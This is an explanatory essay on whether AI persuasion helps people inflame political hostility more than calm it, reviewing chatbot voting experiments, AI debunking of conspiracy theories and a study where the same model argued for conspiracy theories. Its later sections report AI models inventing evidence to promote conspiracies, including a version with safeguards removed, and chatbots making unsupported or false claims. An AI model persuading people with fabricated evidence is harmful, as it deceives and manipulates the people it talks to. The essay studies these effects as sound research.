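# Does AI persuasion favor inflaming conflict over reducing it?

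## What it would mean for AI persuasion to favor conflict

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, how they feel or what they do. A chatbot can argue with a voter about taxes, a language model can draft ten thousand posts for other people to spread, and social media software can select which posts a person sees. People can use any of these to make two groups hate each other or to calm them down, and it is not obvious which goal the technology helps more. We can borrow a term from military theory and call a technology *offense-dominant* when, at equal effort, people who inflame conflict gain more from it than people who reduce it.

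The question stays in dispute partly because there is a plausible case for each answer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) lays out both cases for a neighboring question, whether AI helps true claims more than false ones. The optimistic case is that people are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones than their reputation suggests, and true claims have more good evidence behind them, so true claims should do well once arguments take almost no effort to produce. The pessimistic case is that invented facts can pass for real ones, so a speaker willing to make them up can choose whichever would be most convincing.

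Hostility has its own pair of stories. Outrage may grip people and travel fast. Yet Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that chatbots persuaded people best when they reasoned politely and talked about evidence, which is an odd way to start a feud. (Though a polite, well-documented chatbot could perfectly well explain why the neighbors are monsters.)

### Dialogue, written content and ranking

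AI persuasion reaches people through three channels, and they differ enough that an answer for one may be wrong for another.

In dialogue, a person and an AI exchange messages, so the AI can answer that person's objections. The standard example of its strength is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, asked each to place themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump), and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The conversation had three rounds of messages and lasted about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Afterwards, participants placed themselves on the scale again.

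Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for traditional ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In later experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. So a short conversation can shift a presidential preference by an amount that campaigns would pay for, and the same tool can be more persuasive in one direction than in the other. But the gap between the two American chatbots comes from one election with one pair of candidates, so it cannot establish a general rule about which kind of message is more persuasive.

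The participants had agreed to take part, and according to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this may have made them more resistant, but people who sign up for a study also read what the chatbot writes, and a campaign can't count on people doing that.

The second channel is written content: posts, articles, ads and scripts that an AI drafts and that people or automated accounts then distribute. The AI cannot react to the reader here, but that may not weaken it much. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic AI-written messages on controversial issues with tailored and interactive ones, and found that neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Tailoring also made no clear difference in the Polish experiment by Lin and colleagues.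 Forbidding the chatbot to personalize its arguments removed 1.6 of the 9.9 points that separated the two groups, too little to distinguish from zero, while forbidding it to use facts removed 7.7. If the effect comes mostly from the claims, much of it might survive when many people receive the same written text.

The third channel is ranking. Social media users have far more posts available than they will ever read, and software decides the order. An AI can change that order (*feed reranking*) so that more people see some posts and fewer see others, without writing anything itself. This affects everyone who opens the app, including people who would never agree to talk politics with an AI.

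### Hostility is not disagreement

Researchers measure conflict in several ways that ordinary speech lumps together. *Ideological polarization* is the distance between groups' positions on issues. *Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. *Partisan animosity*, dislike of supporters of the opposing party, is one component of that gap. Researchers usually measure these feelings with a *feeling thermometer*, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

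These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a country has a left party and a right party of equal size and, for simplicity, that supporters of both give the same thermometer ratings.

| | Start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward own party | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Warmth toward other party | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Affective polarization (the gap) | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Average position on taxes, left and right (0–100) | 30 and 70 | 40 and 60 | 30 and 70 |
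| Ideological polarization (the distance) | 40 | 20 | 40 |

In Case A, the parties have closed half the gap between their positions on taxes, while their supporters have come to dislike each other more. Case B is more misleading for anyone who relies on a single number. People like their opponents less than before, but affective polarization has fallen by 10 points because their liking for their own side has dropped even more.

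Something close to this separation appeared in the American experiment. Across all participants, the groups that talked to the two chatbots ended up 2.9 points apart on the candidate scale. But Lin and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in their feelings toward Democrats (0.0 points, with a margin of about one point either way) or Republicans (0.3 points, with a similar margin).

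In Canada and Poland, feelings did change. Canadians who had talked to the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, rated Conservatives 3.9 points warmer than did those who had talked to the chatbot for his Liberal rival, Mark Carney. In Poland, people who heard arguments for a candidate felt 4.5 to 5.1 points warmer toward that candidate's voters than did people who heard arguments for his opponent. Because both groups had talked to a partisan chatbot, we can't tell from these gaps whether one bot warmed people or the other cooled them. But the researchers had told the bots to be positive and respectful, and it seems quite possible that a chatbot campaigning for a candidate also reduces hostility among people who had disliked that candidate's supporters.

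AI can also improve a political conversation without changing anyone's position on the issue. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The partner reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Neither person's policy positions changed, so an evaluation that measured only those positions would have found no effect.

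Animosity matters most for conflict, and ideological distance matters less. Two parties can disagree sharply about taxes and still take turns governing a country for a century.

### Borrowing the offense-defense balance

Security scholars have argued for decades about whether particular weapons favor attackers or defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) informally define this balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them, a definition nearly everyone in the field accepts. They trace the idea to a foundational 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who considered both how much a dollar of attack accomplishes against a dollar of defense and how much a side gains by moving first. Later writers, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, mostly set the second question aside as a separate subject.

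They also insist that any balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. When historians describe how the balance has shifted over the centuries, for example, they usually mean the balance for European states trying to seize territory. Likewise, the claim that AI persuasion favors conflict is too vague to test until someone specifies the channel, the people using it, and what they want to achieve.

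To make the idea precise, Garfinkel and Dafoe let $A$ stand for the attacker's investment, $D$ for the defender's, and $F(A,D)$ for the success that the attacker can expect. They then ask for the smallest attacking investment that achieves a chosen level of success $S^*$, and compare the defender's investment with it:

$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

A larger ratio means an easier attack. To adapt this to persuasion, let $A$ be what some people spend on raising partisan animosity in a population and $D$ what others spend on lowering it there. Let $F$ be the expected net change in animosity, and set $S^*$ to zero, so that the two efforts cancel. The ratio is then the number of dollars spent on lowering animosity that one dollar spent on raising it can offset. If the ratio is above 1, the technology is offense-dominant.

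In the simplest case, each side's effect is proportional to its spending. Suppose it costs \$1 to make one person one point colder toward the other party and \$3 to make one person one point warmer. Then the ratio of the second cost to the first is 3, whether the two sides spend thousands of dollars or billions.

Real ratios need not stay constant. Garfinkel and Dafoe model ground invasions and cyberattacks, and in both cases increased spending by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. At first the attacker can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered, but eventually the defender spends enough to cover everything. For example, they note that a wall along the whole length of a border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it.

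Whether persuasion behaves like that depends, I think one has to say, on the objective.

Someone who wants to start a riot needs only a few hundred furious people and can look for them anywhere, while someone trying to prevent it has to cover the whole country. Neither side has this advantage when the goal is to shift the national average on a feeling thermometer, a survey rating of how warmly people feel toward a group, because every person counts equally toward the average.

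The analogy fails in one respect. A fortress does nothing until someone attacks it, whereas a calming message can lower animosity below where it started, even when no one is trying to inflame it. Both sides are trying to change the same thing, the level of animosity. Defenders can also make inflaming conflict harder without trying to change how the public feels, for instance by building AI models that refuse to do it.

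### Force, cost and outcome

People who say that AI persuasion favors conflict may mean any of three things.

- **Force:** a single inflaming message or conversation changes feelings more than a single calming one.
- **Cost:** inflaming is cheaper per unit of effect, once one counts production, distribution and everything else.
- **Outcome:** society ends up more hostile after both sides have taken up AI.

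Only the cost claim matches the definition of offense-dominance. Evidence for the other claims doesn't settle whether AI persuasion is offense-dominant, though people often quote it as if it did.

An inflaming conversation can be more persuasive than a calming one and still cost more per point of persuasion. Suppose an inflaming conversation moves people 4 points and a calming one moves them 3, but the mainstream AI companies block inflaming conversations, so anyone who wants one must run a private model at twice the price. Inflaming people then costs 50% more per point. Conversely, an inflaming message can be less persuasive than a calming one but cost less per point if people pass it on for free.

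Summarizing the experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, Bailey and Torres report that chatbots did worse when they tried tactics such as stirring up anger than when they discussed evidence calmly. Those experiments measured agreement with a candidate or a policy, so they tested anger only as a means of winning agreement. They don't show how well an AI would do if its goal were to make people angry.

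The outcome claim is even further removed from the technology itself, because it also depends on who uses it and how much they spend. If inflaming and calming conflict cost the same but ten times as many people want to inflame it, society becomes more hostile even though the technology favors neither side. If philanthropists and platforms outspend the inflamers five to one, a ratio of 3 in the inflamers' favor does not make up the difference.

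*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that historical death rates from conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance. By the same reasoning, a rise in a country's thermometer gap after chatbots arrive would not show that chatbots are offense-dominant, and a flat gap would not show that they aren't. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and argues that welfare first falls and then rises as offense gains the advantage. States do best when defense is strong. They do worst in the middle, where deterrence requires heavy arms and the wars that still happen are large. When offense is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be short and less damaging. This curve should not be applied to political hatred, which has no quick victories to limit the damage. But it does show that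 even in security studies, where the concept comes from, a shift toward offense does not always make everyone worse off.

### Truth, justice and asymmetric weapons

The asymmetry most often confused with this one is the *truth advantage*, the extra persuasive force, if any, that an argument has because its conclusion is true. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that is stronger in the hands of the good guys, because under good conditions it can only prove things that are true. He called violence and rhetoric symmetric because they can serve either side. Martin Luther King and Hitler, for example, both made moving emotional appeals, King for good ends and Hitler for bad ones. In Alexander's view, someone who relies on symmetric weapons wins only by coincidence.

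Asymmetric weapons might also favor the wrong side. In *Asymmetric Weapons*, a short reference entry on the term, Ravid notes that Davis Kingsley objected to Alexander that some strategies work better for the bad guys.

Much of the persuasive force of AI dialogue comes from factual claims, but those claims need not be correct. Vargiu and Nai report that in the companion study in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, the settings that made chatbots most persuasive also made them less accurate. Chatbots that produce many factual-looking claims are not using logic in Alexander's sense, so their persuasion only resembles his good case.

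An experiment that compares how well AI persuades people of true and false claims does not measure whether AI is better at inflaming conflict or calming it. If the most damaging things one can say about each party are true, an AI that is much more persuasive when its claims are true will be very good at making people despise each other. An AI that is no more persuasive with true claims than with false ones could still favor peacemakers if people were more willing to believe kind things than cruel ones.

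Three invented cases show what the definition can and cannot bear.

Suppose a chatbot accurately tells voters that officials of the governing party stole flood-relief money. The voters become angry, and their warmth toward the party drops 10 points. By the thermometer measure, the chatbot has inflamed conflict, but a free press is also supposed to report such theft. Surveys don't always distinguish anger at those officials from dislike of the party's voters. Lin and colleagues asked Poles about each candidate's voters but asked Americans about "Democrats" and "Republicans", which cover both politicians and ordinary supporters. Animosity toward ordinary supporters is the better measure of conflict, and the flood-relief story need not raise it much.

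In the second case, a chatbot falsely assures a minority that the militia gathering outside town has no hostile plans. People believe it and their animosity falls, but calming them does harm because they stay home and the militia attacks. Diplomats know this pattern from the 1930s, when British leaders treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited and concessions would satisfy him.

The third is a campaign against an unjust law. The campaigners want conflict because the earlier calm benefited only the people the law favored. For a while, their success will mean colder feelings between the groups, and someone who calmed the conflict early might preserve the injustice.

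So "inflame" and "calm" can only describe whether someone raises or lowers animosity, not whether they are right to do so. "Offense" and "defense" are likewise only labels from the borrowed theory, and in the second and third cases they are applied to the wrong people. An offense-dominant technology would help the campaigner against the unjust law as well as the demagogue. People who worry about it are assuming that demagogues are more common or do more damage, which is reasonable but uncertain.

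### Counting the total effect

Force per contact gets the headlines because experiments measure it well. What a campaign achieves depends on more than that:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{people reached} \times \text{share who take part} \times \text{effect per contact} \times \text{persistence}$$

*People reached* includes those who get a message secondhand because someone shared it. The *share who take part* is the fraction of them who have the conversation, read the post or see the ranked feed. *Effect per contact* is the change in the chosen measure, in points, right after the contact. *Persistence* is the share of that change that remains after a stated time.

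Lin and colleagues measured each person before the conversation, right after it, and again more than a month later. They estimated persistence as the share of each person's immediate change that remained at the last measurement, holding the starting point fixed. A value of 1 means no decay, and 0 means nothing is left. This definition excludes delayed effects, which appear later in people who did not change at first. According to Vargiu and Nai, roughly a third of the effect remained in the American experiment, so a shift of 3.9 points would leave about 1.3.

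A worked example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose a campaign invites one million opposing voters to chat with its bot and 2 percent accept. The conversation moves them 3.9 points, and a third of that lasts a month:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 3.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 26{,}000$$

Suppose the campaign instead shows the same million people an ad. Half of them watch it, it moves them 1 point, and again a third of the effect lasts. Counting one person moved by one point as one unit, the total is about 167,000. That is more than six times the chatbot's total, though the ad's effect per person is a quarter as large. The chatbot would match the ad only if about 13 percent of voters agreed to talk to it. Both participation rates are invented, but the difficulty of getting people to take part is real. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author on the chatbot experiments, calls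 getting people to engage with the bot at all a high bar.

How long an effect lasts matters more when a campaign repeats its messages. If each monthly contact adds $e$ points and a share $p$ of the accumulated effect survives each month, the total effect just after each contact levels off at $e/(1-p)$. That is 1.5 times the effect of a single contact if $p$ is one third, and ten times if $p$ is nine tenths. This assumes later messages work as well as the first, which is optimistic. Even so, a modest difference in how long the effects of inflaming and calming messages last could outweigh a large difference in their initial size.

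One can test the cost claim by dividing each campaign's total effect by its spending, then comparing the effect per dollar of inflaming conflict with that of calming it.

### The case for offense-dominance

With these pieces in place, the argument that AI persuasion favors conflict comes down to five premises.

1. Inflaming is at least as forceful per contact as calming.
2. Its effects last at least as long.
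3. It spreads further, so each message reaches more people.
4. Those who inflame have more motive and lower costs.
5. Defenders cannot make up the difference.

Premises 1 to 3 concern effect per contact, persistence and people reached, which the formula multiplies together. The conclusion can therefore hold even if one of these premises is false. If inflaming had half the effect per contact of calming but reached three times as many people, its total effect would still be 50% larger, assuming equal persistence. Refuting premise 1 refutes the conclusion only if the shortfall in effect per contact is larger than the advantage from the other premises. Premise 3 is not enough to establish the conclusion on its own either, though people tend to rely on it after looking at their own feeds.

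Premise 4 combines a claim about costs with a claim about motive. Lower costs bear directly on offense-dominance, which compares the two sides at equal effort. Motive affects how much effort each side will make, and so the outcome. Lower costs alone do little to show that AI favors inflaming conflict, because AI has cut costs for everyone. Bailey and Torres expect cheap chatbots to let poorly funded campaigns compete with rich ones, but peace groups may run such campaigns as easily as extremists can. The premise requires costs to have fallen *further* for inflamers, perhaps because they can skip fact-checking.

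Premise 5 extends the argument from the technology to society. Defenders might spend more, use channels that inflamers cannot, or persuade AI companies and platforms to favor their side. The share of people willing to talk to a calming chatbot matters most here. If those with the most animosity are also the least willing, extra spending will mainly reach people who were already calm.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Researchers have tested force per contact in both directions with the same AI. Costello and colleagues found it about equally good at promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, which is enough for premise 1 if hostility behaves like belief, but that is a large assumption. On persistence, studies show that the effects of treatments meant to lower animosity decay. A fair comparison also needs the decay of inflaming effects, and to measure that, a researcher would have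 to make participants hate each other and leave them that way for a month before trying to reverse it.

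## AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can help reduce conflict comes from *debunking dialogues*, conversations in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the person believes. Until recently, many psychologists would have expected these to fail, because on a popular account, people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as feeling in control or special, and facts won't persuade them to give up a belief they need.

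In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that people who believe conspiracy theories had never heard a good enough counterargument. Someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center has often read more about steel than the people who argue with him. A leaflet written for all believers can't address his particular reasons, but a language model can, because its training data covers nearly every theory in circulation.

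### The original experiment

Later studies of debunking dialogues mostly copy the procedure that these three researchers devised.

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory that they find credible, along with the evidence that convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condenses this into one sentence. The participant rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
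3. The survey software randomly picks 60 percent of participants to discuss the theory with the AI. The rest discuss something unrelated with it: firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.
4. The AI receives the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to talk them out of it. The two exchange three rounds of messages, which takes 8.4 minutes on average.
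5. The participant rates the same sentence again. In the first of the two studies, they also did so ten days and two months later.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more, which is roughly a fifth of the belief they started with. In the first study, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought it more likely false than true, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

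The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. It also held for politically charged theories such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election, where belief fell by 10.6 points.

Two months later, belief had not measurably rebounded. About 14 percent of participants skipped the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points. In the American election experiment, by comparison, only about a third of the effect on candidate preference lasted a month.

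The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories dropped by 3 points right after the conversation and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later.

A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the AI's messages as true and one as misleading. The AI did not reduce belief among participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra (the CIA's mind-control experiments), though there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

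In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about the paper's data by publishing an expression of concern, a notice that journals use while they investigate a paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the rules for excluding participants differed between the article and the analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers had reported these problems to the journal. In September 2026, they released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, whose main analyses cover 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20 percent. The more detailed figures above come from the article as first published, so some may change slightly.

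The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the effect in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Why it works

These conversations could have changed people's minds because the AI was polite, seemed neutral, wrote at great length, or supplied evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which of these mattered by removing or altering them one at a time. The first study had 1,290 participants, whose initial belief averaged about 82.

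| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the original method | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
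| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Two further versions changed how the researchers measured belief, and produced falls of 13.3 and 10.3 points.

Only the No Facts version was clearly weaker than the baseline. After adjusting for people's initial beliefs, its effect was about 7 points smaller, a loss of roughly two-thirds of the baseline effect. None of the other versions differed credibly from the baseline, but the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. Disclosing the AI's aim reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, though the data are compatible with a 6-point reduction or a small increase. So we can be fairly confident that a debunking AI can disclose its aim and keep at least half of its effect, though disclosure may weaken the effect somewhat.

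Without evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings. In 91 percent of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The AI made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Empathy, which peacemakers have traditionally relied on, was a poor substitute for evidence, at least for changing beliefs.

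The participants' explanations are consistent with this. Those whose belief fell mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their particular claims, and few mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

A second study, with 903 participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message from the AI and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. After adjusting for starting belief, the single message had about 79 percent of the dialogue's effect. That could make debunking much easier, since a person can read one message without agreeing to an argument. However, the AI tailored each message to what the participant had written about their theory, so someone would still have to find out what each person believes and why.

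The conversations also don't depend on people deferring to a machine. In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that they still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. People who trust AI more change their minds somewhat more, but the effect is still about 11 points among those with low trust.

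These experiments use "evidence" to cover statistics, sources, specific claims and reasoning. The No Facts instruction removed all four at once, so nobody knows which matters most. Evidence can also persuade without being sound, since Costello and colleagues found that the same kind of dialogue can promote conspiracy theories.

### When there is little evidence yet

If evidence is the main reason these dialogues work, debunking should be hardest just after a shocking event, when rumors are spreading and nobody knows much. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this twice, in the days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, suspected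 a conspiracy behind the shooting.

Debunking dialogues reduced belief by about 7 points in both experiments, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. They also did better than a list of 15 verified facts about the event, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. The effect was roughly half of that in the 2024 paper, even though the AI had little information about the events.

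It did so partly by arguing differently. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts than it does with old conspiracy theories. It put more weight on reliable sources, on open questions, and on how little anyone could yet know. It is tempting to conclude that the effect was smaller because there were fewer facts. But after Kirk's death, the AI had more information and argued much as it does about old theories, yet the effect was about the same size. (It also had some trouble with the facts it did have. In 34 conversations, the AI told people that Kirk had not been murdered.)

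It is less clear whether these conversations made people more skeptical of later rumors. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. People who had been through a debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about this second attempt. But debunking in the Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later mass shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan.

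### Election denial

Most of these results provide little evidence about conflict between groups, because someone can stop believing that NASA faked the moon landing without becoming less hostile to any rival group. Theories that accuse a rival group are more relevant, such as the claim in American politics that Democrats stole the 2020 election.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. An AI fact-checked the claim each person had made, tailoring its arguments to the person's information in one version and to their values in the other. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong did. The two versions did not differ significantly, and the strongest election deniers changed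 the most.

*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Accurate information raised Republicans' confidence in American elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of research. The increase was still present two weeks later, after the 2024 election.

A University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, had less encouraging results. Most participants finished with the views they started with, and the study concludes that short factual rebuttals rarely change beliefs that rest on distrust or partisan identity. The AI also strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, which may have weakened the treatment.

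These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a minority of people who change a lot can produce a sizable average effect. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, 1,058 people explained their reactions after talking to an AI that was free to use evidence, and 474 of them (45 percent) had not lowered their belief at all. A campaign against election denial would probably also change some people's minds, but many others would not change theirs.

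### From false belief to hostility

A Republican who comes to accept the 2020 election result may dislike Democrats as much as before. He has lost one reason to think they would do anything to win, but he may have many others. Or his dislike may have come first and led him to believe the election was stolen, in which case giving up that belief would not remove the dislike.

The most direct test of this concerns prejudice against Jews. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, including the claims that rich Jewish families manipulate world events and that historians have exaggerated the Holocaust. Their study, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, was supported by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism.

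The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second chatted with the model about working from home. The third did the same, then read a notice that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The notice made the purpose of the study obvious without giving any arguments, so the third group's answers show how far people will change their answers only to please the researchers or to avoid looking prejudiced.

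Participants' reasons for believing conspiracy theories varied a great deal. One theory held that Jews are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population, and 60 percent of the claims made in support of it were each made by only one person. A standard leaflet would not have addressed most of the claims.

The debunking dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points relative to the chat about working from home and by 9.3 points relative to the notice. The effect was about as large as for ordinary conspiracy theories, but it was weaker among the people who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly.

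Before and after the conversation, participants also rated how favorably they viewed Jews, from 0 to 100. Across the whole sample, the dialogue made no significant difference (a gain of 0.95 points). But among the 266 people who started below 50, favorability rose 7.3 points more than with the unrelated chat and 6.1 points more than with the notice.

A gain of 7.3 points among 266 people out of 1,224 would by itself raise the overall average by about 1.6 points, which is more than the increase the researchers found, so there is no sign that anyone else became warmer. But the people who view Jews unfavorably are the ones whose views most need to change, and their conspiracy beliefs were also harder to shift, which makes the result more impressive. The researchers planned in advance to check whether the effect depended on initial favorability, so they did not find it by searching the data for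 any group that showed one. Still, 266 people split among three groups is a small sample for a claim this important.

The follow-up about five weeks later is weaker evidence. Using the method from the election experiments, Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49 percent of the change in belief remained, as did 53 percent of the change in favorability among those who had started out unfavorable. That method includes any change since the first day, whatever caused it, and does not directly compare the randomly assigned groups. When the researchers compared those groups, they still found an effect on belief but no significant effect on favorability. The gain in favorability may have faded or been too small to detect by then.

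Even so, the study is the best evidence that correcting belief in a false accusation against a group can reduce hostility toward that group. It would be useful to repeat the test with theories about Democrats or Republicans.

Attempts to find effects on more extreme attitudes have mostly been limited by how few participants hold them. In the Kirk experiment, researchers asked participants whether members of their own party are justified in threatening opponents or using violence against them. Debunking made no difference, but average support was only about 12 out of 100 even among people who had talked about cats and dogs instead. Similarly, the 2024 paper found no significant drop in people's willingness to join a protest in support of their theory, but few had been willing to begin with. People who might attack a politician are rare and unlikely to take part in an online survey.

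The participants are paid volunteers. They did not know when they signed up that the study would be about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so the samples are not limited to people who seek out correction. But the participants in *Just the Facts* were much more educated than Americans in general (56 percent had a college degree, against 36 percent). Few studies have tested the dialogues outside surveys, where believers can simply leave the conversation.

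Debunking can also change how people treat those who still believe the theory. In the second study of the 2024 paper, participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore believers or argue with them. This may slow the theory's spread, but more arguments and broken ties don't obviously reduce conflict.

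## The same AI arguing for conspiracy theories

The debunking method does not require the theory to be false. Costello and colleagues expected language models to be good at debunking because the models have a lot of information and can respond to each believer's specific reasons. A model that argues *for* a conspiracy theory has the same two advantages.

Premise 1 is that trying to inflame people is at least as effective per contact as trying to calm them. In the most direct test so far, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the same AI argue for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They measured belief in the theories, which is quite different from hostility, but nobody has run as clean a comparison on hostility itself.

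### Two directions, one set of instructions

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. A language model screened the answers, and anyone who sounded like a firm believer or skeptic got one more try. As in the debunking experiments, participants then rated a one-sentence summary of the theory from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 continued.

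The researchers randomly assigned half of these people to a debunking dialogue and half to a *promoting dialogue* (which they call "bunking"), in which the AI argued for the theory. The AI's instructions were otherwise the same. It had to make the most compelling case it could, and it could invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that some information might be inaccurate. They typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again.

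The first three studies all used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI.

| Study | Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief after promotion (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 | Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | Standard, with an instruction to be truthful | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two studies, the AI was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary model also argued for conspiracy theories when asked.

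The study had no control group that talked about something else, so the table shows only before-and-after changes. If ten minutes of thinking about a theory lowers belief by one point whatever the AI writes, then promotion is one point stronger than the table suggests and debunking is one point weaker. That two-point shift in the comparison wouldn't turn a tie into a large difference, but it is as large as the gaps in the first two rows.

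The theories also varied in plausibility. They included the moon-landing hoax and theories about the Kennedy assassination and 9/11, but also the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which may be true. Promoting a theory therefore did not always mean arguing for something false, so the comparison is a slightly imperfect test of whether truth has an advantage.

### Telling the AI to be truthful

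Study 3 repeated Study 2, except that the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments instead of allowing it to invent evidence. This kind of instruction, called a *truth constraint*, barely affected debunking but cut the effect of promotion from 11.9 points to 4.6.

Part of this drop came from the roughly 15 percent of promoting dialogues in which the AI did not really argue for the theory. Often it began by doing so, then started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by about 14 points in these conversations, which lowered the average for the whole group.

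We can work out roughly what happened in the other 85 percent. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 8 points when the AI did as it was told:

$$0.85 \times 8 - 0.15 \times 14 \approx 4.7$$

About 4 points of the lost effect, a little more than half, came from having to argue using true claims, and the rest came from the AI switching sides. Even when the AI stuck to its task, promotion was about 3 points weaker than debunking on comparable theories, though the margin of error only just excludes zero.

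The researchers did not randomly assign people between Studies 2 and 3, and the participants in Study 3 were about eleven years younger on average. They also did not preregister Study 3, and they label its results exploratory. But if the younger group had simply been harder to persuade, debunking should also have been less effective in Study 3, and its effect hardly shrank.

### Misleading people with true statements

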